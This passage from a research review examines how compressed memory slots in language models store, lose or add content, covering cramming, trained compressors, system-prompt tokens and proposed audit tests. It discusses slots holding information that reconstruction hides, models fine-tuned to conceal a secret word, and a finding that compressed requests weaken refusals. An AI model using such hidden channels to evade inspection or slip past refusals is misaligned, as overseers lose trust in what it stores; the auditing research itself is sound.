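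The paper nevertheless calls the combination of both parts "strictly necessary" for good compression, but its results only partly support this. With 8,000 unrelated instructions, adding copying examples improved the score, to a maximum of 3.53. With 2,000 instructions, more copying examples lowered it from 3.29 to 2.78. That decline is hard to reconcile with the main results, where the paper's standard setting uses 2,000 of each and scores 3.29. GPT-4o judged only five texts per question set, so small differences in score deserve little weight.

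The study measures how the reader scores without the text, a baseline that the 500xCompressor tests lack. On short stories that an AI invented for the study, the reader scored 0.40 without the story, 4.36 with it and 4.08 with slots at a compression ratio of 16. The reader could not have known the stories, so its answers in the last case must have come from the slots.

Deng and colleagues make the best case for copying as a training objective. They added a loss that rewards slots from which a small decoder can recover the nearby tokens. At a compression ratio of 4, exact recall rose from 40.6 to 62.0, and the score for ranking documents by relevance rose from 23.4 to 27.4. Scores for the two kinds of document question rose by half a point or less. At a ratio of 16, the added loss had almost no effect, with exact recall rising only from 13.8 to 14.7.

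Training can produce such gains without copying. Deng and colleagues also tried giving more weight in training to words that are hard to predict without the earlier segments. This raised exact recall to 54.3, a gain almost two-thirds as large as the one from the copying loss.

Two differences may explain why copying worked so much better here than in *Latent Context Compilation*. A separate single-layer decoder does the copying, so the main model never has to reproduce the text. The slots can therefore become easier to decode without making the main model more likely to repeat its input. Deng and colleagues' main model could also adapt to the slots, while the reader in *Latent Context Compilation* was frozen. No experiment has separated the effects of these two differences.

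### Near-perfect copies and weak predictions

Memory slots can also be made from images of text. In 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-OCR, which renders text as an image and encodes the image in about one vector for every ten text tokens. A language model can reconstruct the text from these vectors with high accuracy, which raised hopes that images could serve as a compact memory for long conversations. Lee, Yang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Optical Context Compression Is Just (Bad) Autoencoding*, tested whether vectors that allow good reconstruction are also useful for other tasks.

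Lee and colleagues compared DeepSeek's image encoder, which has 400 million parameters, with two encoders that work on the text directly. One is mean pooling, which averages the embeddings of neighbouring tokens. The other is a small convolutional network, which they call the hierarchical encoder. Each encoder passed its output to DeepSeek's language model. They first trained each encoder and the language model together to reconstruct 1,000-token passages from Wikipedia, then trained them further to predict the next 1,000 tokens. The baseline was truncation, which keeps only the last part of the passage, as ordinary text.

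The table gives perplexity, which is 1 for perfect prediction. The lengths differ slightly between methods because each encoder can produce only certain numbers of vectors.

| Method | Vectors or tokens | Reconstruction | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 1,001 | | 4.80 |
| Image encoder | 278 | 1.03 | 5.06 |
| Mean pooling | 252 | 1.04 | 5.02 |
| Hierarchical encoder | 252 | 1.00 | 4.96 |
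| Truncation | 278 | | 5.02 |
| Image encoder | 78 | 1.14 | 5.29 |
| Hierarchical encoder | 65 | 1.01 | 5.14 |
| Truncation | 78 | | 5.18 |

The image encoder reconstructs passages well, but it never predicts the continuation better than truncation does. The hierarchical encoder beats truncation at every ratio, so improvement is possible. With 65 vectors, its reconstruction perplexity is 1.01, which means the vectors supply almost everything needed to reproduce 1,000 tokens. Yet they help predict the continuation only about as much as the last 115 tokens of plain text, which give a perplexity of 5.13.

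Lee and colleagues also trained the image encoder on the continuation task without first training it to reconstruct the Wikipedia passages. The results were almost the same, and slightly better at three of the four sizes. The extra reconstruction training therefore brought no benefit, though the encoder's original training in reading text from images had already included plenty of reconstruction.

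Predicting the next words is a weak test of what a memory contains, because it depends mostly on the latest words, which truncation keeps exactly. Lee and colleagues therefore also asked 9,794 questions about names, dates and other details spread evenly over the passages. On these questions, all the encoders beat truncation at similar lengths, measured by the log-likelihood of the correct answer (closer to zero is better). At a compression ratio of about 4, the hierarchical encoder scored −1.66, the image encoder −1.75, mean pooling −2.05 and truncation −2.60. The full passage scored −1.07. When truncation had removed the part of the passage with the answer, it usually scored about −3.1, which serves as a baseline for guessing.

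The encoders' advantage is less clear when the model has to produce the exact answer. The model answered 7.1% of questions exactly with the hierarchical encoder's 65 vectors, compared with 39.8% with the full passage and 6.7% with the passage truncated to 77 tokens. The encoder's vectors made the right answers more likely, but seldom likely enough for the model to give them.

Lee and colleagues measured reconstruction before the training on continuations, which changed both the encoder and the language model, and did not measure it again afterwards. That training rewards whatever helps predict the next thousand words, which a date from early in the passage rarely does, so the vectors may have lost such details by the time the model was asked about them. These scores therefore don't show that a model can fail to answer 93% of questions about a passage even when its vectors hold a nearly perfect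 record of it. The results for 500xCompressor are ambiguous in the same way.

### Fidelity as a prerequisite

Many researchers still treat good reconstruction as a condition for good compression, or even as its definition. *CCF* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a copying test to measure what its compressor loses, and states that "higher reconstruction fidelity reflects more effective compression". *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this view. It compares several existing compressors on six question sets, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and finds that those with lower F1 scores also have higher reconstruction loss. Ye, Yan and colleagues suspect that poor retention of the text is a main reason why models answer less well from compressed text than from the full text.

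Liu and colleagues' results show the same pattern and its limits. The table lists BLEU scores for copies after pretraining and F1 scores after fine-tuning at a ratio of 15. EPL is related to 500xCompressor and spaces the positions of its memory tokens evenly across the passage.

| Compressor | Pretraining objective | BLEU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context autoencoder | Continuation and copying | 12.02 | 44.50 |
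| 500xCompressor | Continuation and copying | 87.21 | 49.35 |
| EPL | Continuation and copying | 97.50 | 51.52 |
| Semantic anchors | Continuation and copying | 98.19 | 51.73 |
| Semantic anchors | Copying only | 99.94 | 49.93 |
| Semantic anchors | Continuation only | Not measured | 54.95 |

In the first four rows, which differ in design but share their objectives, better copies accompany better answers. The last three rows share a design but differ in objective, and the best copies there accompany the worst answers. These results are compatible because a better design gets more of the passage into the slots, which improves both copying and answering, whereas extra effort on copying with the design fixed may improve only copying. The correlation that Ye and colleagues found is across designs, so it is a reason to look for better designs, but it does not mean that a given compressor will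 answer better if it learns to copy better.

Another experiment by Ye and colleagues bears more directly on what slots contain. Compressors often pass on only the vectors from their last layer. For each layer of a frozen model, they averaged the vectors in groups of four, trained a small network to convert the averages into slots, and measured how well a reader answered questions from the slots. The last layer gave the lowest F1. Middle layers were best for questions whose answer is a phrase in the text, while early and late layers helped more with questions that require reasoning.

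By the data-processing inequality, a later layer's vectors contain no more information about the passage than the previous layer's. F1 still rises between some layers, so the later vectors must hold the information in a more usable form, in the sense of Xu and colleagues. A drop in F1 is harder to interpret, because the later layer may have lost the information or only made it harder to use.

If a reader can write out an exact copy of a passage from a set of slots, the slots contain the facts in the passage, even if the reader answers questions poorly when using the slots directly. It could regenerate the passage first and answer from the copy, and it should do about as well as with the original. Poor direct answers would show that the facts are hard to reach in one step, which matters a great deal for the usefulness of the slots but doesn't mean they are incomplete. This argument requires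 both scores to come from the same slots. In the studies by Liu and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, further training took place between the two tests, so the earlier copying scores cannot show what the final slots still held.

If a reader reproduces the source text poorly from memory slots but answers questions about it well, that is evidence that the slots hold part of its content, as long as the reader could not have answered without them. A compressed memory that yields only a garbled copy may therefore still hold enough facts to answer questions about the people it describes. In Deng and colleagues' tests, facts close to the main topic were the most likely to survive, so an auditor should be especially slow to conclude from a garbled copy that a memory mainly about its user has lost its facts.

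Comparisons of training objectives are limited evidence about what the slots contain. Semantic anchors gained three points without copying practice, which shows that such practice was a poor use of training for that compressor and those questions. The slots may still hold most of the passage's wording, since training to predict a continuation may preserve it as a by-product. Liu and colleagues gave no copying score for their best compressor, and its reader had not been trained to write out a passage from slots. As with AutoCompressors, a fair test would first have to train a decoder to do this.

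## What slots do to the model besides reproducing text

A model that reads memory slots can do badly because the slots lack information it needs or because they disrupt its processing. Most experiments replace the passage with slots, which makes these two causes hard to tell apart. If the slots are placed before the original passage instead, the model still has every word, so a lower score must come from disruption.

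### Crammed vectors next to the original text

Tarasov and colleagues ran this test with crammed vectors, which a search fits to one text at a time without a compressor. They used two multiple-choice benchmarks with four options per question. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible ending to a short scene description, and ARC-Easy asks school science questions. For each of about 500 questions per benchmark, they crammed the question's text into a vector and put the vector in front of that text. They counted the option with the highest average probability per token as the model's answer.

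The table gives accuracy in percent. The figures with a vector cover only the questions for which the vector gave a perfect copy under teacher forcing. For these models, that was at least 95% of the questions.

| Model | HellaSwag, text only | HellaSwag, vector and text | ARC-Easy, text only | ARC-Easy, vector and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9 | 40.8 | 63.5 | 43.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 53.6 | 37.0 | 67.3 | 56.0 |
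| Pythia-1.4B | 44.0 | 37.6 | 53.1 | 49.1 |

Guessing would score 25%, so on both tests Llama lost more than half of its margin over guessing. The texts are short, and a Llama vector can hold well over a thousand tokens, so overfilling the vector did not cause the loss.

The scoring rule does not fully account for SmolLM2's drop. When Tarasov and colleagues scored only the answer's tokens, the model lost about 13 points on HellaSwag and 12 on ARC-Easy. It lost 16 and 13 when they averaged over the question's tokens as well, and the main figures for SmolLM2 are close to the results from that method. Including the question's tokens could produce a drop by itself, because a crammed vector makes them nearly certain, which changes how the average treats long and short answers.

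Given only the vector, without the text, SmolLM2 scored 35% on HellaSwag, 31% on ARC-Easy and 23% on ARC-Challenge. The two ARC scores, which are for science questions, are close to guessing, although the model could write out each question from the same vector. This is not very surprising, because the search fits the vector so that the question's first word comes next, while the test puts an answer there. In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) likewise got Llama-3.1-8B to regenerate all 60 test texts, some more than 200 tokens long, from their vectors, but could not get it to use the stored text for anything else without fine-tuning.

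To check whether any unfamiliar vector in front of a text would do similar damage, Tarasov and colleagues put a random vector in the same place and tested the model on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Each prompt contained five example questions with answers, then a new question, and the model had to write the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent on 512 questions.

| Model | No vector | Random vector | Vector for the examples | Vector for the examples and the question |
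|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2 | 62.7 | 48.1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.1 | 59.2 | 56.1 | 0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 51.0 | 46.7 | 45.9 | 0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 28.2 | 27.0 | 21.3 | 4.8 |

The zeros are the hardest results to interpret, because the model gave no valid answer in those cases and the paper leaves unclear whether the text of the prompt followed the vector. If nothing followed it, the model may simply have started writing out the prompt, because the search had fitted the vector to make it do that. A random vector is a poor control for this, since it doesn't make a model recite anything.

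The column for the examples is more useful. Llama lost 15 points with a vector fitted to the examples and half a point with a random one. If the same text followed both vectors, the loss came from the fitted vector rather than from unfamiliar input. But SmolLM2 lost almost as much with the random vector as with the fitted one. The copies may also have been imperfect here, especially Gemma's, since only about 6% of its vectors reproduced even the short HellaSwag texts perfectly.

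### Where the disturbance enters

In some layers, the crammed vector receives between 20% and 60% of the attention from later positions. This might harm the model by leaving too little attention for the text, but the first position normally receives a large share. In ordinary text, the token that marks the beginning gets about 70% of Llama's attention on average, with no apparent harm.

Tarasov and colleagues therefore tested the vector's effect directly with an *attention knockout*. In a chosen layer, they set the attention score between every later position and the vector to minus infinity. Softmax then gives the vector zero weight and rescales the other weights to add up to one, so later positions get nothing from the vector in that layer, and everything else works as before. They measured HellaSwag accuracy and teacher-forced reconstruction while masking the vector in different sets of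 Llama's 32 layers.

The first protocol masked one layer at a time. Masking one of the earliest layers sharply reduced reconstruction accuracy but left HellaSwag accuracy unchanged or slightly higher. Masking one of the late layers, where the vector gets the most attention, barely changed either score.

The forward protocol masked the lowest layer, then the lowest two, and so on up. HellaSwag accuracy returned to its level without a vector after only the first several layers were masked, while reconstruction got steadily worse. The reverse protocol started from the top layer and worked down. HellaSwag accuracy stayed near its damaged level through most of the network and recovered only when the masking reached the early layers. Both smaller models, Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B, showed the same pattern.

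The order of the layers helps to explain this. In the early layers, information from the crammed vector enters the words' own vectors, which carry it to every later layer. Masking the crammed vector only in the late layers therefore doesn't remove its influence. If the early layers are masked instead, the words' vectors form much as they would without the crammed vector. The late layers can still attend to it, but even a large attention weight has little effect if the value vector it multiplies contributes little. A small contribution would explain why masking the late layers hardly matters, though the experiment did not measure that contribution.

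*Periodic Weak Spots* (2026), a study of models with compressed caches, points out that a component may matter even if knocking it out has little effect, because other components can compensate. One late layer might compensate for another, for example. The reverse protocol mostly addresses this concern because it masks all the late layers together, and the harm remains. The early layers can therefore cause the harm without the late layers, which are not enough to cause it alone.

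The knockouts did not separate the text in the vector from whatever disturbs the model. Both enter through the early layers, and masking enough of those layers to restore the task score also stopped the model from reproducing the text. The disturbance may be a side effect of how the vector makes the model produce the text.

If so, a search that limits changes in the early layers should find a less harmful vector. Tarasov and colleagues tried something close to this by adding a second term to the cramming loss:

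Loss(w | m) + α · (average of 1 − cos(hᵢ, h′ᵢ))

Here hᵢ is the model's internal vector for token i of the text w with the crammed vector m in front, and h′ᵢ is the same vector without m. The average covers all tokens and, in this test, the first five layers. SmolLM2 then received vectors for 32-token passages and had to write 64 tokens, first reproducing the passage and then continuing it. A language model judged the results for 16 passages. The copy was adequate for 15 of them, with or without the extra term. With the term, 10 continuations were coherent instead of 8, and 12 were relevant instead of 10. This suggests that vectors that reproduce a passage equally well can affect the continuation differently, but a difference of two among 16 passages is weak evidence.

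### One token in place of a system prompt

A system prompt is text that a developer puts before the user's messages to set a model's role and rules. It is meant to change behaviour, so it is a harder test of what a slot preserves than a passage of facts to look up. In *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026) keep the model frozen and search for one vector to fit each system prompt. They train this vector, which they call a behaviour-equivalent token, both to reproduce the prompt and to have the same effect.

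They begin by training a separate copy signal, a, once for each model. When a follows any text in the input, the model should repeat that text. For a system prompt s, they then search for a vector m with two losses. The copying loss is

Loss(s | m, a)

For the behaviour loss, the model first answers a user's query q with the full prompt in front of it, which gives a response r of T tokens. The vector should lead the model to the same probabilities at every step:

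(1/T) Σ KL( P(· | s, q, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) ‖ P(· | m, q, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical. Dong and colleagues flatten both distributions first, so that less probable tokens count for more. The total loss is 0.1 times the copying loss plus 0.9 times the behaviour loss. The search needs example queries but no correct answers, and afterwards the token works without the copy signal.

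One of their tests, RoleLLM, has prompts of about 337 tokens that tell the model to play one of 95 characters. Its score is the percentage of replies that GPT-4o prefers to a reference reply from an earlier GPT-4 model. The other main test, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems, with a prompt of about 1,584 tokens that includes worked examples. Its score is the percentage of correct answers. Dong and colleagues also trained tokens with parts of the method left out:

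| In front of the query | Llama-3.1-8B, RoleLLM | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-4B, RoleLLM | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 73.7 | 38.8 | 70.0 |
| Full system prompt | 69.3 | 82.0 | 94.5 | 82.4 |
| Token trained on copying only, no copy signal | 21.4 | 2.5 | 52.2 | 64.2 |
| Token trained on copying only, with copy signal | 19.5 | 2.5 | 59.2 | 66.2 |
| Token trained on behaviour only | 55.1 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 77.8 |
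| Token trained on both, no copy signal | 51.1 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 75.1 |
| Token trained on both, with copy signal | 66.2 | 81.7 | 92.9 | 83.2 |

Dong and colleagues report that the full method keeps about 99% of the original prompt's performance, averaged over four models and two tests, RoleLLM and GSM8K. This figure overstates the token's effect, because Llama-3.1-8B reaches 87% and 90% of that performance with no prompt. For Llama, the token recovers about 65% of the prompt's benefit on RoleLLM and 97% on GSM8K. For Qwen, it recovers nearly all of the benefit on both tests.

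Training a token only on copying gives much worse results. With such a token in front of the query, Llama solves 2.5% of the mathematics problems, compared with 74% with nothing in front. Missing information cannot explain this drop, since leaving out the whole prompt does far less harm. *Latent Context Compilation* similarly found that the reader scored lower with slots trained only to support copying than with no text.

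The token probably prompts the model to recite the text as well as storing its content. Dong and colleagues introduced a copy signal to prompt recitation instead, so that the token would only have to hold the content. The signal alone made almost no difference for Llama, possibly because the copying loss doesn't stop the token from prompting recitation too. The behaviour loss penalises that, and with both losses the copy signal raised Llama's scores by 15 and 8 points. It also made the search more reliable. In five runs with the 1-billion-parameter Llama on GSM8K, accuracy varied from 7% to 41% without the signal and stayed at about 43% with it.

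Qwen is a partial exception. Its copying-only tokens did better on RoleLLM than no prompt, so some of the character description must have influenced the replies.

It is uncertain how accurately the copying-only tokens reproduced their prompts. A 337-token character description fits easily into one vector for Llama-3.1-8B. The mathematics prompt is slightly longer than the average book passage that progressive cramming could store, though its worked examples repeat many phrases and may be easier to store. RoleLLM is therefore better evidence on whether a good copy preserves behaviour. If the copying-only token and the final token both regenerate the character description, an auditor would get the same text from each, even though the first wins 20% of comparisons and the second wins 66%.

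A token can also work better than the text it replaces. On a test of dialogue from the Harry Potter books, replacing a prompt with two example dialogues by its token lowered perplexity from 26.1 to 20.3. The search for the token had used other queries from this test and the model's responses to them, so the token was not a function of the prompt alone, and the data-processing argument does not apply. The token may have carried information about what such dialogue is generally like. It may also have lowered perplexity by making the model less overconfident.

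### Interference or stored content

Taken literally, the exclusivity claim is false for these crammed vectors, because adding one changed the model's answers even when the text was already in the prompt. But this is little evidence about whether a memory can hold secret facts or instructions. The cramming search had no other message to store, and lower scores on science questions don't indicate that one was stored.

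Interference is a simpler explanation. Many vectors satisfy the cramming loss, and the search stops at one of them regardless of its other effects on the model. In the HellaSwag test, the model has to judge what comes after the text ends, where the loss never applied.

The harm is probably smaller with trained compressors. A compressor has to work for many texts, and its training usually includes predicting a continuation or responding to prompts. Slots that ruined the reader's answers would raise that part of the loss. Such a term can have a large effect; in Dong and colleagues' ablation, adding the behaviour loss raised Llama's GSM8K score from 2.5% to 82%. But the term also rewards slots that push the reader towards the kind of response it gave in training, so a compressor trained this way may interfere less with the reader and steer it more.

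### Slots from trained compressors

*Evaluating Compressed Memory* (Oh, Jwa et al., 2026) provides the clearest measurements of such steering. One of its experiments uses xRAG, a trained system that converts a passage into a single input vector. The experiment gave a frozen model 11,313 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and varied what came with the question. All figures except F1 are percentages.

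| With the question | Output contains a correct answer | Output is exactly a correct answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.0 | 1.3 | 19.4 |
| A vector of zeros | 57.6 | 1.3 | 19.5 |
| Vector for another question's passage | 56.5 | 5.1 | 24.8 |
| Vector for the retrieved passage | 65.7 | 6.3 | 29.9 |
| The retrieved passage as text | 65.9 | 1.6 | 21.9 |

A vector for the wrong passage did not help the model find more answers, but it made the model almost four times as likely to give the answer and nothing else. The right vector led to a correct answer as often as the right text did, and again the vector produced far more exact answers. Apparently xRAG vectors act as an instruction something like "answer briefly" whatever passage they come from, and regenerating the passage would not reveal this. The effect was different on two other question sets, where the wrong vector still raised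 F1 by about four points but hardly changed the share of exact answers. On one of them, it also led to more correct answers.

Another experiment shows that a vector can improve a model's answers without carrying information about the source text. Oh and colleagues trained the network that produces xRAG's vector on questions about scientific papers. In one version, the network received the relevant passage. In another, it received the same fixed input for every paper, so its output was a constant vector with no Shannon information about any of them. F1 was 20.0 with the passages, 12.5 with the fixed input, and 6.8 when zeros replaced the vector, so the constant vector nearly doubled the score relative to zeros. This shows that training can produce a constant part that affects the reader's answers, though it doesn't prove that the vectors for real passages contain the same part.

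Slots from trained compressors can do harm too. Oh and colleagues tested slots from the in-context autoencoder, keeping the compressor fixed and training the reader further. When the reader had to predict repeated words in books, it did better with zeros than with the slots, by 2.3 nats per word (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). This means the slots made the right word about ten times less probable on average. On artificial stories, where the reader needed a fact from earlier in the story, the same kind of slots helped by 7.8 nats. The failure on books may be due more to how the reader adapted to the slots than to the slots themselves.

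*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) found that models refuse harmful requests less often when they receive the requests as slots from trained compressors.

None of these experiments repeats the test on crammed vectors, which gave the reader both the original text and vectors that reproduced it perfectly. The closest result for a trained compressor comes from Ge and colleagues' pretraining. Their slots reproduced short passages almost perfectly, and the reader predicted the following text almost as well from the slots as from the passages themselves. The combined effect of lost information and interference was therefore small, at least for predicting ordinary text and before instruction tuning. No published study appears to have confirmed that a trained compressor's slots reproduce an unfamiliar passage exactly and then measured how they change the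 reader's answers when the passage is also present.

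## Tests that could detect content reconstruction does not show

Researchers already use reconstruction to inspect compressed memory. *One Token per Multimodal Evidence* (2026) describes a question-answering system that stores each piece of evidence in one to eight vectors, and claims that being able to regenerate the text "enhances the interpretability of latent memory". In a similar method from *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), one model reconstructs the source text from a language model's internal vector, and another answers questions about the reconstruction. This recovered up to 17 percentage points more of a text's gist, and up to 9 more of its details, than the best existing method. People can easily check the answers against the reconstructed text. But the second model receives only that text, so it cannot report anything in the vector that the text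 leaves out.

To find such content, an inspector has to examine what the slots do apart from producing the copy. Six kinds of test could help:

| Test | What the inspector compares | Status for memory slots |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | The reader's answers from the text and from the slots | Researchers have used it as a training objective |
| Re-encoding | The slots and a second set made from the regenerated text | A construction from the data-processing argument |
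| Matched pairs | Two slots that give the same copy | Average scores exist for crammed vectors |
| Changed inputs | Slots for one text, made with different other inputs | Direct results for uncompressed caches, indirect ones for slots |
| Probes | A classifier that reads the slots and one that reads the text | Researchers have run it to detect lost content |
| Shrinking | The same slots with less and less room | A construction from the capacity argument, with some related measurements |

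### Substituting slots for the text

The inspector puts the same queries to the reader twice, once with the text w and once with the slots M, and measures how far the answers differ:

D = average over queries q of KL( P(· | w, q) ‖ P(· | M, q) )

If this divergence were zero for every possible query, the exclusivity claim would be true for this reader, whatever numbers the slots consisted of.

Li and colleagues define a perfect compression this way in *Latent Context Compilation*, but they use the definition to train slots, not to audit them. Because they can't know in advance what users will ask, they use copying requests and unrelated instructions in place of real queries. Dong and colleagues trained their behaviour-equivalent tokens towards a similar target. The idea goes back at least to 2022, when, according to Chevalier and colleagues, Wingate and others fitted a soft prompt so that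 the model would predict the same continuations as it did from the full text. An audit needs new queries, because training has already narrowed the gap between the model's outputs from the slots and from the full text on the training queries.

The reader's output from the slots can differ from its output from the text because the slots have lost content or added it. If the reader gives a lower probability to the appointment being on Tuesday when it has the slots instead of the text, the slots have lost something. If its output recommends against booking at the same practice next year, they may have added something. The average divergence counts both, so the inspector should separate queries that the text answers from those it doesn't. Repeating the test with the text next to the slots, as Tarasov and colleagues did with crammed vectors, also helps, because any remaining gap must then come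 from added content or interference.

Even harmless slots should cause some divergence, because the reader receives 128 positions instead of 512. The divergence between the text and a close paraphrase would give a rough idea of how much is normal. A small average does not guarantee that the slots are harmless. If one query in 10,000 produces a divergence of 5 bits and the rest produce none, the average is only 0.0005 bits, so the inspector should also look at the largest divergences.

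### Compressing the copy again

Suppose the reader regenerates a passage exactly and the inspector feeds the copy back into the same compressor. If the original slots held something that was not in the passage, one might expect the new slots to lack it.

For a deterministic compressor that received only the text, this is wrong. Let f be the compressor and ŵ the copy. The original slots are M = f(w), the new ones are M′ = f(ŵ), and an exact copy means ŵ = w, so

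M′ = f(ŵ) = f(w) = M

The two sets of slots contain the same numbers, apart from rounding, and the reader behaves the same way with both. The slots pass the test even if the compressor inferred from someone's shopping lists that they have diabetes, because it infers this again the second time.

Compressing the regenerated text and comparing the new slots with the originals can detect something only if more than the text shaped the originals. Suppose M = f(w, u), where w is the text and u is an earlier message. If the inspector compresses the copy without u, the new slots differ from the old ones wherever u had an effect. The comparison would also detect edits to the stored slots. A difference in slot values doesn't show what u was or whether it affects the reader, so the next step is to compare the reader's answers from the two sets.

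Slots are harder to check when the method runs a separate search for each text. Repeated cramming gives quite different vectors for the same text, so a difference between vectors is weak evidence of extra content. Slots from *Latent Context Compilation* may also vary from run to run. The inspector would have to compress the copy several times and check whether the original slots behave differently from all the new ones. An error in the copy can also cause a false alarm, because the compressor then receives a different text.

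By the same reasoning, a system could store the new slots and delete the originals as a precaution. If the copy is exact, this removes whatever came from other inputs and should keep the text.

### Two slots with the same copy

If two slots regenerate the same text exactly and affect the reader only through that text, they should have the same effect on any other task. If their effects differ, at least one of them also affects the reader in some other way, but the test doesn't show which one.

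Tarasov and colleagues report averages for such pairs. They ran their multiple-choice tests for both original and progressive cramming, with a vector placed before the question's text. The table gives accuracy in percent, again only for vectors that reproduced the text perfectly under teacher forcing.

| Model and benchmark | Text only | Original cramming | Progressive cramming |
|---|---|---|---|
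| Llama-3.1-8B, HellaSwag | 61.9 | 40.0 | 40.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 63.5 | 47.7 | 43.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, HellaSwag | 53.6 | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, ARC-Easy | 67.3 | 53.3 | 56.0 |

The largest gap between the two methods is 4.4 points, which could be chance, since each benchmark has only about 500 questions and the two averages come from slightly different questions. The first row is more informative because the two kinds of vector score within a point of each other, yet both lower Llama's score by more than 20 points. Slots can therefore match because they share a side effect.

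Averages can also hide differences, since two vectors that each lead to 40% correct answers may succeed on different questions. Counting how often the two vectors for one question lead to different answers would be a better test. Dong and colleagues' copying-only and final tokens would be a promising pair to compare, if both reproduce the prompt exactly.

A trained compressor is deterministic, so it cannot produce two different slots from the same text by itself. To get such a pair, the inspector needs either a second compressor for the same reader or a change to the first compressor's other inputs.

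### Changing the compressor's other inputs

The most direct test is to keep the source text fixed and vary every other input that could affect the slots. If the regenerated text stays the same but the model reading the slots gives different answers, the slots contain information from those other inputs.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran a version of this test on systems in which one language model passes its KV cache to another instead of a written message. These are full caches, not compressed slots, but the logic is the same. The sender read a private list of four invented names, each paired with an invented word. The receiver saw only a question naming one of the words, and had to choose which of the four names went with it. The question stayed fixed while the researchers changed the cache that came with it. They also ran the test on medical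 exam questions, which the receiver could often answer alone. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent correct:

| Cache given to the receiver | Private list | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 100 | 75.2 |
| From a list that cannot answer the question | 24 | |
| From another question | 11 | 74.8 |
| Zeros | 2 | 60.5 |
| Random numbers of similar size | | 0 |

With the private list, the content of the cache clearly reached the receiver. When the receiver had a cache from another question, about 64% of its answers matched that question's correct option, which explains why it did worse than guessing.

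On the medical questions, the right cache beat zeros by almost 15 points, but a cache from the wrong question did about as well as the right one. The gain therefore came from having a normal cache at all, and an inspector who compared the right cache only with zeros might wrongly credit it to the cache's content. The tiny difference between the right and wrong caches does not show that the right cache was empty, since the receiver had little need for its content. An inspector should therefore plant information that the reader cannot get elsewhere, ask about it, and use slots with other planted information as the control instead of zeros.

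*Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) reports tests of whether the contents matter in vectors that a model generates while reasoning about images. Average accuracy changed by at most 2.7 percentage points, although other interventions on the same vectors strongly affected the models. Moving a vector from one example to another transferred little information specific to the original example. So a vector can occupy the position of a memory and affect the model without serving as a memory of the particular example.

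For recursive compressors, the other inputs are the earlier segments of the document. Chevalier and colleagues made a relevant comparison, though not for this purpose. An older design, the recurrent memory transformer, passes on only the 50 slots from the latest segment, so those slots must hold anything kept from earlier segments. With one, two or three compressed segments before the text to be predicted, its perplexity was 6.02, 6.02 and 6.01. The latest slots therefore seem to have carried very little useful content from earlier segments. AutoCompressors improved slightly, from 5.98 to 5.94 and 5.93, but they also give the reader the earlier slots, so the improvement doesn't show that the latest slots contain older material. Also, because perplexity is an average over all words, a single name or instruction could pass from segment to segment without visibly changing it.

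An inspector can also vary the compressor's weights. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did something similar with a model trained to describe another model's internal vectors in words. For each of four base models, the researchers fine-tuned one copy to conceal the word "moon", one to conceal "ship" and one to conceal "snow". All three copies received the same prompt, so the differences between their descriptions could only have come from the weights. The descriptions stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. An equivalent test for memory slots would compress one passage with two versions of a compressor, only one of which had trained on the dental practice's private letters.

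### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether the slots for a telephone message also contain information from other parts of the call. All the figures here are invented. The inspector takes 200 messages from different businesses and compresses each one twice, once after the caller remarks that the owner is retiring and once after the caller remarks that the owner is staying on. The reader receives only the slots for the message.

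The reader regenerates 180 messages exactly from both sets of slots, and neither copy includes the remark. The inspector keeps these messages and asks the reader, "Is the owner retiring?" The inspector also trains a small classifier on slots for other messages to tell which remark came before the message.

| | After "retiring" | After "staying on" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 180 | 180 |
| Reader answers that the owner is retiring | 117 | 63 |
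| Classifier answers that the owner is retiring | 171 | 9 |

The reader's answer is "retiring" 65% of the time in one column and 35% in the other. The message is the same, word for word, in both columns, so it cannot explain this 30-point gap. With 180 messages, chance would typically produce a gap of about 5 points. The exclusivity claim is therefore false for these slots.

The reader is right 65% of the time about a fact with even odds, so its answers provide

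1 + 0.65 log₂ 0.65 + 0.35 log₂ 0.35 ≈ 0.07 bits

about the remark. The classifier is right 95% of the time, which by the same formula gives about 0.71 bits. The slots therefore contain far more about the remark than this question brings out, and another question might have a larger effect.

Suppose the reader had answered "retiring" 90 times in each column. If the classifier had still done as well as before, the remark would be in the slots without affecting the answer to this question. If the classifier had also scored 90 and 90, the inspector would have no sign of this remark, but the result would not show whether the slots pick up the caller's name or mood.

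### Probes and what the text already reveals

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some property from a vector, and it can find content that a written description leaves out. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which a decoder trained with a reconstruction objective described a model's internal vectors in words. The descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right vector from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same vectors.

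A successful probe needs two checks. The first is a *control task*, in which the inspector assigns random labels to recurring names or topics and trains the same probe to predict them. If the probe predicts these labels equally well, its original success may come from memorising rather than from anything the slots make easy to read. The second is a *text-only baseline*, a classifier or language model that predicts the property from the text alone. A probe that detects diabetes from the slots for a year of shopping lists proves little if a similar classifier can detect it from the lists themselves.

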